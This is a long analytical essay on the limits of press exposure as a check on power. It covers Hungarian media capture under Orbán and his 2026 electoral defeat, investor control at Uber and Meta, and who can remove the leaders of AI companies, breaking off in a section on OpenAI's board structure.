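The government began with what it could change by law. András Pethő, a co-founder of the investigative outlet Direkt36, describes the sequence in GIJN's *Five Questions on How Independent Hungarian Media Beat Orban's 'Propaganda Machine'* (2026). In 2010 Fidesz passed a media law that created a new regulator, run by loyalists. The government turned next to the public broadcasters, because parliament makes their rules and the state funds them, and within a year or two they were repeating its messages. According to Reuters' *Orban's media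 empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026), Krisztina Balogh, a reporter at the public television service from 2016 to 2018, later wrote that her editors once wanted a doctor who would say on camera that migrants spread disease.

Private outlets needed advertising, and the state was one of the country's largest advertisers. Szeidl and Szucs (2017), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, tested whether state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, used their advertising to reward media owners friendly to the government. They compared these companies' advertising spending from 1994 to 2016 with that of private advertisers, who presumably just wanted to reach customers. Until 2015, most of the outlets friendly to Orbán belonged to his former college roommate, Lajos Simicska, and Simicska's business partners. Under right-wing governments, state-owned companies shifted their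 spending by 37 percentage points towards Simicska's daily, Magyar Nemzet, and away from its left-wing rival, Népszabadság. Under left-wing governments, their spending roughly followed the market.

The shifts were even sharper when an outlet changed hands or its owner changed sides.

| Event | Share of state-owned companies' advertising | Private companies' advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's partner buys the free newspaper Metropol, 2011 | Metropol's share of print advertising rises from 20% to 50% in one month | Hardly changes |
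| Fidesz wins the 2010 election, a year after Simicska's group bought several billboard companies | Their share of billboard advertising rises from 30% to over 80% | Stays below 30% |
| Simicska falls out with Orbán, February 2015 | His two dailies' share of print advertising falls from 60% to 20% | Does not change |

Metropol's readers picked it up in underground stations, and its audience can't have become different within a month. Shared political values don't explain the billboards, because billboards carry no articles.

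Outlets published less about corruption scandals when they had the government's favour. After the quarrel, the share of Magyar Nemzet's articles that dealt with these scandals rose by 1.25 percentage points compared with a smaller right-wing daily that Simicska did not own, nearly reaching Népszabadság's share. A business group connected to the central bank governor's cousin bought the news site Origo in 2016. The site's corruption coverage then fell by 1.65 points compared with its main competitor, and state-owned companies moved their advertising to Origo. These are large changes, because only a few per cent of articles dealt with corruption, even in critical outlets.

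Simicska had a personal reason to attack Orbán by then, so his newspaper's new interest in corruption may have come from anger as much as lost income. In their 2021 published version, Szeidl and Szucs found that owners' political beliefs and advertising money both influenced coverage. In an earlier draft, they also estimated that each dollar reaching a friendly owner cost the government about $1.90, which is the transaction cost τ in Besley and Prat's model of capture. The state companies paid this, so Orbán personally paid nothing.

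The quarrel had shown the risk of depending on one owner. In a television interview, Orbán urged wealthy supporters to invest in the media and said this could not be a task for the government. *The rise of KESMA*, an investigation by the International Press Institute, traces what they bought. The biggest buyer was Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán whose companies won €1.67 billion in government contracts between 2018 and 2020. He acquired Mediaworks, a publisher that had closed Népszabadság, and through it most of the country's local dailies. The day before the 2018 election, all the local dailies printed the same interview with Orbán, under a headline urging readers to give both their votes to Fidesz.

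In November 2018 the owners of eight media companies donated them to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The foundation brought together 476 outlets, according to The Orange Files' *The Central European Press and Media Foundation*. Owners rarely give away profitable companies, and IPI takes the donations as a sign that the donors' wealth depended on Orbán's goodwill. The government then declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition law. According to Daily News Hungary's *Government Info Centre*, the government argued that saving print media was in the public interest and that it had made twenty such declarations before. By 2020, 86% of government advertising was going to KESMA, the public broadcaster and other pro-government outlets.

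As audiences moved online, Fidesz's allies set up Megafon, a group of paid influencers who attacked the opposition on social media. It took in €7.1 million in 2022 from unknown sources. Peter Erdelyi, who directs the Center for Sustainable Media, writes in Transitions that Megafon's videos were crude and drew few viewers on their own, so their backers spent enormous sums advertising them. He thinks the aim was less to persuade people than to make political discussion so unpleasant that sensible people would avoid it.

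The state also spied on reporters. In 2021 Direkt36 and foreign partners revealed that someone had used Pegasus, spyware that takes over phones, against Hungarian journalists, opposition politicians and businesspeople critical of the government. Two of the targets worked for Direkt36. It later emerged that the Hungarian state had bought Pegasus. Orbán's government always denied putting pressure on the media.

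Some of the reporters who lost their jobs in the takeovers started outlets that were harder to capture. Pethő had resigned from Origo in 2014, when its previous owners gave in to the government. He and his colleagues asked readers to pay for Direkt36 instead of seeking investors, because they had seen an owner pass on political pressure. They also published online, where the government had least control. Such outlets remained a small part of the market, and the state broadcaster still dominated the rural areas where Orbán was strongest.

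### Years of stories, few consequences

Until 2024, exposing a scandal in Hungary usually led to nothing further. In 2018, the authorities closed an investigation into Elios, a company linked to Orbán's son-in-law. The Pegasus revelations did not make the intelligence services more independent. After Orbán won his fourth consecutive two-thirds majority in 2022, control of the civilian services moved from the interior ministry to the Prime Minister's Office, under one of his closest confidants.

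Some courts ruled against the government, but it often did not comply. Zsuzsanna Wirth, an editor at Direkt36, says in GIJN's *'I Didn't Really Sleep'* (2026) that authorities refused almost all the outlet's requests for public information, and sometimes kept refusing after a judge had ruled for the reporters. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judges Orbán did not choose, repeatedly found Hungary's surveillance rules unlawful, but in March 2026 the intelligence services still needed only a minister's permission to spy on someone.

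Voters could have removed Orbán in 2014, 2018 or 2022. Political Capital attributes his victories partly to changes in the electoral system and a weak opposition, and partly to a widespread belief, even among many people who disliked the government, that he would win whatever anyone did. This resembles the problem of Chwe's marchers, who stay at home because each expects the others to. Dissatisfied voters could learn more about Orbán from a corruption story, but it gave them no reason to think an opposition party could beat him.

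### The pardon scandal and its unexpected result

In February 2024 Balázs Kaufmann, a journalist at the news site 444.hu, reported that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a man who helped hide sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák, a former minister under Orbán, resigned that month. No prosecutor or court had to act, and nobody could dispute who had granted the pardon. But the Hungarian presidency is largely ceremonial, and Orbán stayed in office after losing an ally, much as Italian party leaders had stayed on after dropping accused deputies.

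The story also led Péter Magyar, a Fidesz member, to break with the party. He denounced the government's greed in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel, and took over leadership of a small party called Tisza. In June 2024, three months after he entered politics, Tisza won 30% of the vote in the European elections. CJR's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* (2026) recounts that when Magyar called on Kaufmann at a press conference after the 2026 election, he said they were all standing there thanks to this journalist. That was partly flattery, and Kaufmann found it uncomfortable. Still, the pardon story probably damaged Orbán more than any of the corruption stories did, by changing one insider's mind.

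Magyar's background made him hard to attack. He knew how Fidesz ran its smear campaigns and had sources who told him what was coming, so he could warn the public. Political Capital thinks his warnings about an alleged sex video involving two prominent Tisza figures may have discouraged pro-government outlets from making full use of it. Psychologists have found in other settings that people resist manipulation better when warned about it. Political Capital relies on that research and does not measure how well the warnings worked in Hungary.

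### A film, an advertising ban and a campaign of fake videos

In February 2025, Direkt36 released "The Dynasty" on YouTube, a documentary showing how Orbán's family had grown rich through state contracts and public funding. It passed a million views in less than two days and 4.2 million by the spring of 2026, mostly from inside Hungary, which has fewer than ten million people. Some people will have watched it more than once, but Pethő writes in Nieman Reports' *How Hungary's Independent Media Held the Line* that it reached people who normally watched only pro-government television, including an old friend from his conservative home town who had known nothing about the family's wealth.

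Later that year Fidesz lost its most effective tool on social media, paid political advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, politicians, government agencies and other groups affiliated with the party spent €9.2 million on political advertisements on Google and Meta, 87% of all such spending in Hungary. The two companies then stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union because a new EU law was about to regulate such advertising. Pro-government groups got some advertisements past the filters by setting up new pages or disguising the political content, but they could no longer advertise on the same scale. In the last week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions.

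Some of their posts were AI-generated videos, which often got through the filters. They wanted voters to fear that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. One realistic clip showed a little girl waiting for her father to come home, and then showed him being captured and executed. It drew about 1.5 million views on two Fidesz pages. In Political Capital's survey, 73% of social media users had seen manipulative AI-generated political content. It had fooled more than a third of them, and another 52% had not been sure whether it was real.

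The pictures were convincing, but the message persuaded few people outside the party's base. Among government supporters, 78% believed that Ukraine and Western countries were trying to draw Hungary into the war, but 62% of the population as a whole rejected the claim. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, while the campaign was at its most intense. These polls did not compare people who had seen the videos with people who had not, so the fall might have been larger without the videos. Political Capital also reports that 90% of respondents called such content unacceptable in politics, but this is weaker evidence that the campaign failed, because people can disapprove of a technique that works on them.

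Orbán won in 2022 by promising to keep Hungary out of the war in Ukraine, but by 2026 his closeness to Russia had become a weakness. Reporters had published leaked conversations in which his foreign minister discussed EU sanctions with Russia's foreign minister, and Magyar used them to argue that the government itself had endangered Hungary's sovereignty. Almost half of Hungarians expected Russia to interfere in the election, while far fewer expected Ukraine or the EU to do so.

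### The detective's story

On 24 March 2026, less than three weeks before the vote, Direkt36 and the news site Telex published the investigation that Magyar compared to Watergate. Telex's *Inside the covert operation to bring down the party* (2026) describes how the case began in July 2025 with an anonymous tip accusing two computer specialists who had worked for Tisza of planning to film children for pornography. An intelligence agency called the Constitution Protection Office telephoned police leaders to insist on quick searches before the tip had reached the responsible police unit. Officers raided both addresses within a week and found no child pornography.

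Detectives found hundreds of screenshots on the two specialists' devices, showing messages from someone who used the name Henry. He had been trying to recruit the younger specialist to spy on Tisza and help take control of its computer systems, so that his team could paralyse them before the election. He predicted the leak of a list of Tisza supporters a day before it happened. The specialists had built a camera into a belt to expose him. Under pressure from the intelligence agency, police leaders told the detectives to investigate the belt rather than Henry.

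The documents gave strong evidence that the agency had interfered in a police investigation, but they did not show who Henry was. Detectives believed that only a secret service could have run such an operation, but they had no direct proof, and the agency told police it had no connection with him. Telex's *Clearing up the scandal that has cast suspicion* (2026) points out that a letter the agency's director wrote after publication did not address the claim of pressure on the police. The leader of the Fidesz group in parliament called the affair a Ukrainian secret service operation and Direkt36 a foreign-funded portal, according to The European Conservative's *Exposed! Hungarian Tisza Party's Ukrainian-Linked IT Specialists*. When Magyar demanded an investigation into the abuse of state power, the chief prosecutor's office told Reuters that it did not react to political statements. It added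 that police had been investigating a suspected offence against Tisza's computer systems since November.

One of the detectives, Bence Szabó, had recorded a video interview with Direkt36 in case the police came after him. The police searched his home the night the story appeared, and his lawyer told the reporters to release the video. Wirth says the video mostly repeated what the reporters had already published, but it drew millions of views because people could see an officer giving up his career. Others then came forward, including a soldier who told Telex that Orbán's son had influenced military decisions. The two specialists appeared at rallies and at a large concert a few days before the election.

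Szabó, like Mark Felt of the FBI, went to reporters because he distrusted how his superiors were handling a case. In Washington, prosecutors and a Senate committee could pursue the evidence, but no Hungarian institution did so before the vote, so Szabó had to appeal directly to the public. The search of his home drew more attention to the story, as Nixon's dismissal of Archibald Cox had done.

### Why Orbán lost

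On 12 April 2026, Tisza won 55.8% of the domestic list vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 36.3% and 52 seats, and the radical-right party Mi Hazánk took the remaining six. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral system to its own advantage, but the system favours whichever party is largest, so this time it enlarged Tisza's victory.

The order of events helps in judging the explanations.

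| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pardon scandal; Magyar breaks with Fidesz |
| June 2024 | Tisza wins 30% in the European elections |
| February 2025 | Direkt36 releases "The Dynasty" |
| June 2025 | Medián poll: Magyar beats Orbán as the more competent potential prime minister, 53% to 44%; more people expect Tisza to win than Fidesz, 42% to 38% |
| Autumn 2025 | Meta and Google end political advertising in the EU |
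| 24 March 2026 | Direkt36 and Telex publish the secret-service story |
| 12 April 2026 | Tisza wins the election |

By June 2025 more Hungarians expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. Neither the advertising ban nor the detective's story can have caused this, because both came later. They may have stopped Fidesz from recovering, and may have enlarged Tisza's victory. The size of the victory mattered because a party needs 133 seats to change the constitution and remove the protections Orbán had built into it. Tisza won only eight more than that, so a modest late shift could have decided whether it reached 133.

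Political Capital's explanation fits these dates best. Political Capital argues that propaganda stopped working when it could no longer override everyday experience, such as falling living standards and failing hospitals, and when people had a credible alternative to vote for. Pethő makes a similar point about shoppers who heard that the economy was doing well but saw prices rise every month. Hardship alone doesn't explain the change, though, because he dates the decline to the last five or six years, and Orbán won easily in the middle of that period. "Credible alternative" also partly just means a politician whom many people support. The change in expectations gives the phrase some content. Once Tisza had won 30% in a real election, for the European Parliament, dissatisfied voters could see how many others there were, an effect similar to that of the loudspeaker on the villagers in Oaxaca.

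Erdelyi accepts that the government's defeat had many causes but concentrates on the internet. A government can buy a newspaper or withhold advertising from a broadcaster, but it can't easily do the same to thousands of people who each have their own audience and income. The history of social media in Hungary only partly supports this. Hungarians were already using it in 2022, when Orbán won two-thirds of the seats, and until the autumn of 2025 Fidesz could pay for attention there. Its advantage shrank when two American companies stopped selling political advertisements for reasons that had little to do with Hungary. Magyar's posts then drew more reactions than Orbán's, but he was already the more popular politician, so the reactions may reflect his lead rather than explain it.

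Pethő, whose outlet published both the film and the detective's story, calls the idea that reporters brought about the change "a huge misunderstanding of our role". Like Katharine Graham's statement after Watergate, this goes against his own interest. But he is mainly denying that Direkt36 had political aims, a charge the government made for years, and reporting can affect an election even if the reporters don't intend it to. He does claim that investigative journalism kept working while other checks on the government collapsed. The pardon scandal suggests that this mattered a good deal. Magyar had stayed in Fidesz through many years of corruption stories and left over this one, though nobody can know whether he would have left anyway.

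Media capture also seems to have harmed Fidesz itself. Friendly pollsters kept reporting large Fidesz leads, and Political Capital thinks much of the party believed them. "We deceived ourselves", a Fidesz politician admitted afterwards. A better-informed party might have changed its policies or replaced its leader in time, but it might also have interfered more seriously with the vote.

Hungary is a difficult case for the view that the press is the strongest check. Sixteen years of reporting did not get captured institutions to act, and prosecutors stayed loyal even in the last three weeks before the election, when polls suggested that the government might fall. Accountability came only through that election, which Fidesz had tilted but still had to win. Hungary is also a difficult case for the rival view, that a story is useless until somebody with power takes it up. Nobody in Hungary had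 the power to remove Orbán when the pardon story was published in 2024, but the story helped a challenger emerge who could defeat him.

Orbán had allowed a contested election and let the outlets that informed voters keep operating. Hungary's EU membership gave his government reasons to keep up appearances, and Pethő says the government cared about how its takeovers looked. Erdelyi warns that leaders willing to block websites, shut down the internet or arrest critics can defeat a decentralised press.

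### After the vote

After Orbán conceded defeat, the media system he had built collapsed within weeks, partly before the new government took office. TV2, the most popular television channel, dismissed its news director and took its main news programme off the air. The news site Index admitted that a document it had published as Magyar's secret plan for tax rises did not come from Tisza. Novinky's *V Maďarsku kolabují média, která podporovala Orbánovu vládu* (2026) reported that by June the daily Magyar Nemzet had laid off half its staff and the website Pestisrácok had laid off everyone. Many of these outlets had depended on state advertising, which Magyar had promised to stop.

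The government that replaced Orbán's now has a two-thirds majority, as he did when he captured the media. In July it took the state broadcaster off the air, according to Euronews' *Hungary pulls plug on state broadcaster in post-Orbán purge* (2026). Shortly before, Bea Bodrogi, a lawyer for Direkt36, had urged the government to reform public media slowly and by legitimate means.

Prosecutors have become active too. Marin's *Surpriză în Ungaria* (2026) reported that in September the prosecutor general asked parliament to lift the immunity of two former ministers and, in a separate case, of Magyar himself. Two members of Orbán's government will remain in custody until February 2027 over the distribution of about €47 million from the National Cultural Fund, according to Teraz.sk's *Dvaja členovia bývalej Orbánovej vlády zostanú vo väzbe do februára* (2026). In November Hungary appointed a new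 top prosecutor, Péter Fejes, to lead the campaign against corruption. It is too early to tell whether he will be as free to investigate the new government as the old one. In December, Pester Lloyd's *Elios-Ermittlungen wieder aufgenommen* (2026) reported that prosecutors had reopened the Elios case, eight years after the authorities closed it.

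## Uber and Facebook: when investors removed an exposed founder and when they could not

Owners and directors have roughly the powers over a company that voters, legislatures and courts have over a government. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can normally dismiss the chief executive. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned in June 2017, four months after a former employee published the first damaging account of life there. Mark Zuckerberg still runs Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, although more than eight years have passed since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Both men held shares that carried ten votes per share, but only Zuckerberg had enough to outvote all the other shareholders.

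### Four months at Uber

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote in a blog post that her manager had sexually harassed her and that the human resources department had dismissed her complaints. The post spread quickly, and Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm to investigate. The same month Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer now at Uber had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before leaving Waymo.

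In March The New York Times revealed Greyball, a software tool that showed a fake version of Uber's app to officials trying to enforce local rules against its drivers. Federal prosecutors in California and New York sent subpoenas. In June several outlets reported that an Uber executive had obtained the medical records of a woman whom a driver had raped in India. Benchmark's *Verified Complaint* (2017) sets out this sequence. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that owned about 13% of Uber, was suing Kalanick, so the complaint gives only one side's account of his motives.

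In March one Uber director, Arianna Huffington, told reporters that the board was confident in Kalanick, but two others privately turned against him, according to Deccan Herald. Holder's firm meanwhile conducted more than 200 interviews and collected over three million documents. Uber published the firm's recommendations on 13 June, and the first was to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities. He went on indefinite leave. Directors had also seen findings that the public version left out, and TechCentral reported that several investors expected Kalanick's part in some of the incidents to keep hurting the company.

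A week later, two Benchmark partners met Kalanick at his hotel in Chicago and handed him a letter from five investors who together held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the shares. The investors told him to resign immediately and permanently, citing "recent revelations" and publicly reported allegations. He resigned that night. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter in full.

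### Why Kalanick gave in

Issac wrote in *Uber founder Travis Kalanick resigns as CEO* that Kalanick still controlled a majority of the voting shares, but Benchmark's complaint put his own holding at about 16% of the votes. Benchmark's figure is more credible because it appeared in a court filing that Kalanick could check. Issac may have included the votes of Kalanick's allies, since Kalanick and his allies had together controlled most of the ten-vote shares a year earlier.

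If Kalanick had 16% and the five investors had 40%, the investors needed less than a quarter of the remaining 44% for a majority. But even a majority could not simply have voted him out, because the main shareholders had signed an agreement on who chose each director. In 2016 they had also given Kalanick the right to fill three new seats on a board of eleven. The investors therefore used the letter to ask him to go, though it had no legal force of its own.

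The investors' demand that Kalanick resign drew its force from what would happen if he refused. According to Fortune's *Travis Kalanick Calls Uber Investor’s Lawsuit Against Him* (2017), Kalanick told the court that the Benchmark partners gave him a draft resignation and said they would start a public campaign against him if he did not sign it within a few hours. Benchmark said it held back a fraud suit, and a public move with other large shareholders to remove him, because he promised to resign and accept independent directors. Other shareholders complained, in a letter that Fortune (2017) printed, that Benchmark had demanded his resignation "under threat of public scandal". In all three accounts, the investors could still threaten Kalanick with publicity after four months of bad press.

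Uber was also vulnerable to a public fight. It was losing money, had raised more than $11 billion from investors, and would need more before it could sell shares to the public. It had gone two years without a properly qualified finance chief, which was one of the complaints in the letter. Its backers could lose billions if its valuation of nearly $70 billion fell, so they had a financial reason to act that had little to do with shock.

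Kalanick might have held out longer if his mother had not died in a boating accident in May. He said he was stepping aside so that Uber would not be "distracted with another fight".

Benchmark and Kalanick disagreed about how much Benchmark had known before the stories were published. Benchmark claimed that Kalanick had hidden the misconduct from it when it agreed to the three board seats. Kalanick replied that Benchmark had known of all the allegations against him by then and had kept supporting him until May 2017. Both had an interest in their versions, and the court never settled the question. If Benchmark was telling the truth, investors who already had power over Kalanick lacked only the facts, and learned them from the press. If Kalanick was telling the truth, his investors had tolerated the conduct until customers, staff and other investors also knew about it.

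### What Kalanick kept

Two days after resigning as chief executive, Kalanick gave up the board seat that went with the job and appointed himself to one of the three he controlled. He then declined to sign the amendments he had promised. That August, Benchmark complained in a letter to Uber employees that he was still involved in running the company and that some people suspected him of scaring off candidates for his old post (Marinova, 2017, *Read Benchmark’s Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It’s Suing Former CEO*). In September, Kalanick filled the other two seats without consulting the board.

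The Japanese investor SoftBank was by then considering a large investment. On 3 October the board agreed to end the ten-vote shares, expand to 17 members and aim for a 2019 stock market listing, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The changes depended on SoftBank's investment. Kalanick voted for them, although they took away most of his remaining influence. In return, he avoided a stricter plan that would have required two-thirds of shareholders to approve his return as chief executive. The deal closed in January 2018. He left the board at the end of 2019, having sold more than 90% of his shares for over $2.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Former Uber CEO Kalanick to Resign From Company’s Board* (2019).

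The scandal forced Kalanick out of his job within months, but he lost his extra votes only because Uber wanted new capital and the investor who had it was willing to bargain.

### Facebook, from Cambridge Analytica to the Facebook Files

In December 2015 The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, was using data gathered from Facebook users without their knowledge, but little followed. In March 2018 a former employee, Christopher Wylie, gave The Observer and The New York Times a much fuller account. A personality quiz on Facebook had collected information about the people who took it and their friends, and the consultancy had used this to target voters. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

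Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in ten days and recovered by the middle of May. They fell again in July, by 19% in one day, when the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. Some of those costs were for security and privacy, so the scandal may have contributed to the drop, but the investors who sold were reacting to a forecast of profits.

In April Zuckerberg answered questions from Senate and House committees for about ten hours over two days. The hearings made him answer for the company's conduct but did little to enforce consequences, because neither committee could dismiss him and Congress passed no general privacy law in the following years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had more power. In July 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. The company, not Zuckerberg, paid the fine, which was a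 record for a privacy case and equal to about a month of Facebook's revenue.

Advertisers could have hurt Facebook more, since they provided nearly all its income. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising there to protest hate speech on the platform. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year before. Most of its millions of advertisers were small businesses that relied on Facebook more than it relied on any one of them, and each lost little by staying.

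In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. The documents included company research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Shareholders who wanted equal votes quoted her remark that "there is no one currently holding Zuckerberg accountable but himself" in a resolution. The resolution appears in *Dual class capital structure at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of investors who promise to consider social and environmental issues.

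### How Zuckerberg outvotes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction b of a company's shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one. The founder's share of the votes is

v = 10b / (10b + 1 − b) = 10b / (1 + 9b).

This exceeds one half when b exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, which gives v ≈ 60%. The actual figure is 61%, according to ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors.

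If the founder votes against a proposal, it passes only when the fraction of other votes in favour is greater than

1 / (2(1 − v)).

Kalanick had 16% of the votes at Uber, so outvoting him required about 60% of the other shareholders' votes. Zuckerberg has 61% at Facebook, so a proposal he opposes fails even if every other shareholder supports it.

The formula can be applied to Meta's annual meeting in May 2026. The company reports only total votes, but Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists 342 million ten-vote shares as present, which carried 3.42 billion votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of these shares. If their holders all voted as the board recommended, subtracting those 3.42 billion votes from the totals leaves everyone else's votes.

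| Proposal, May 2026 | In favour, all votes | In favour, one-vote shares only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 26% | 85% |
| Hold a yearly vote on executive pay | 27% | 87% |
| Publish results separately for each class of share | 20% | 65% |
| Report on including child safety in executives' pay | 3% | 11% |
| Re-elect Zuckerberg as a director | 94% | 79% |

The first row shows the usual complaint about dual-class shares. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly wanted equal votes and lost by almost three to one. This result was not unusual, since the resolution's supporters estimated that 84% of outside shareholders backed it in 2024, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

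The last two rows suggest that the share structure was not all that saved Zuckerberg. About four in five outside votes were for re-electing him, and almost nine in ten were against the proposal closest to the subject of the Facebook Files. Outside shareholders wanted the power to remove him but, in 2026, showed little wish to use it. They may have seen no point in a protest vote that could not succeed, but they did support the equal-vote proposal, which could not succeed either. A simpler explanation is that Meta had made them a lot of money.

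Outside shareholders had been less content soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2019 about two-thirds of their votes supported giving Facebook an independent chair, which would have taken that post from Zuckerberg. If every share had carried one vote, the proposal would probably have passed with about 58% of all votes, even with Zuckerberg against it. He would have remained chief executive, but with a chair he had not chosen and who could put his conduct on the board's agenda.

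### What changed, and what the courts have added

Exposure did change some of Facebook's practices. In 2018 it restricted the data that outside apps could collect. The FTC's 2019 order required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not dismiss alone, and required him to certify the company's compliance personally. Two weeks after the Facebook Files began, the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. These concessions limited Zuckerberg's freedom somewhat but did not reduce his voting power, and the company could reverse the ones that no regulator had ordered.

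The later lawsuits had more effect than the hearings. Meta agreed in 2022 to pay users $725 million over Cambridge Analytica, and in 2023 dozens of states sued it for allegedly harming young people. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, less than a day of its revenue, for misleading users about children's safety.

Shareholders also sued Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware on the company's behalf. They argued that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect him from being named personally. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Shareholders don't need a majority of the votes to bring this kind of suit, so they can use it against a founder they can't vote out. SpaceX has made such suits nearly impossible by requiring plaintiffs to hold 3% of its shares.

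### Russian companies and the foreign press

Uber and Facebook are only two companies, and they differed in many ways besides their voting rules. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2006), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, studied many abuses of shareholders by Russian companies between 1999 and 2002. For example, controlling owners might issue themselves cheap new shares, shrinking everyone else's stake. Russian courts gave outside investors little protection, so the economists could ask whether the press had any effect where formal checks were weak.

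The economists compared the coverage each abuse received in the British and American press with whether the company later reversed it. A simple comparison would be misleading, because newspapers may prefer to write about abuses that are already causing the company enough trouble to make it back down. The economists therefore looked at which shares were held at the start of the period by Hermitage, a Moscow investment fund that lobbied foreign reporters to write about abuses at companies it owned shares in. Abuses at those companies received extra coverage because Hermitage owned the shares, not because the companies were about to give in.

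Coverage in the foreign press made a reversal more likely, and the result held when the economists used only the extra coverage linked to the Hermitage fund's ownership. This method assumes that Hermitage's ownership affected reversals only through the press. If the fund also sued companies it owned shares in, or complained to officials about them directly, some of the effect may have come from those lawsuits and complaints.

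Dyck and colleagues found that the coverage worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act. This fits Uber better than Facebook. A story in a London newspaper could reach people whose money a Russian company might want, just as the stories about Uber reached investors it depended on. Facebook was profitable enough that it did not need outside capital. The study also found that Russian regulators could respond to foreign coverage when the target was a company, at least in the years around 2000, although no one at the top in Russia faced consequences over the Panama Papers in 2016. However, the study measured only whether abuses were reversed, and reversing an abuse leaves the person responsible in charge.

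### Who can remove the leaders of four AI companies

Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, develop frontier models or are trying to. OpenAI's case is different because no founder has a majority of votes and the company answers to a nonprofit.

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half the votes, but Sundar Pichai is chief executive. The board could dismiss him, and the founders could then replace the board if they disagreed.

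SpaceX protects its founder from removal more than Meta does. Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg, even though he could vote them out afterwards. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk. Only holders of the company's ten-vote shares can remove him, and he owned 93.6% of those shares before the listing, according to investingLive (2026). Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, said in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) that the provisions would "essentially eliminate investor input" for as long as the company exists.

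Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains. A single special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says this is meant to let them weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

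On paper, Anthropic's trust can act without the consent of the company's leaders, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. After a serious exposure, the outcome could therefore depend on the employees. If they sided with the trustees, a board with a majority of trust-elected directors could dismiss the chief executive. To overrule the trust, the founders would also have to stay united, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg each need only their own vote.

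| Company | Who holds the votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Can public shareholders do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | No |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, slightly over half together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | Not if Page and Brin both object |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, 50.1% on general matters | The board, most of which the trust elects; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | No |
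| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Musk, 85.1% before the listing | Only a majority of the ten-vote shares, most of which Musk owns | No |

Investors without votes could still refuse to provide more money, as they might have done at Uber, but that threat is weak just after a large share sale. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It may still have to raise more, because Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Some of the companies it would ask are also its suppliers. Google and Broadcom both bought shares in the sale and earn money when Anthropic buys more computing power, so they have a reason to keep investing whatever the press reports about its leaders.

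## OpenAI, 2024–2026: what reporting changed and what it did not

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without fearing that he would vote them out. Reporters have also published a lot of internal company material. If exposure works best where leaders lack legal protection, it should have worked here.

Critics accuse Altman of misleading colleagues and neglecting safety, and OpenAI disputes much of what they say. Nobody has shown that he is entrenched or that he has misused a model. But even without deciding whether a story was right, we can check whether it led anyone with power over OpenAI to act.

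### Who can remove the chief executive

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. The Group's directors can dismiss Altman. The Foundation appoints all of those directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object on conditions that included the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware News (2025).

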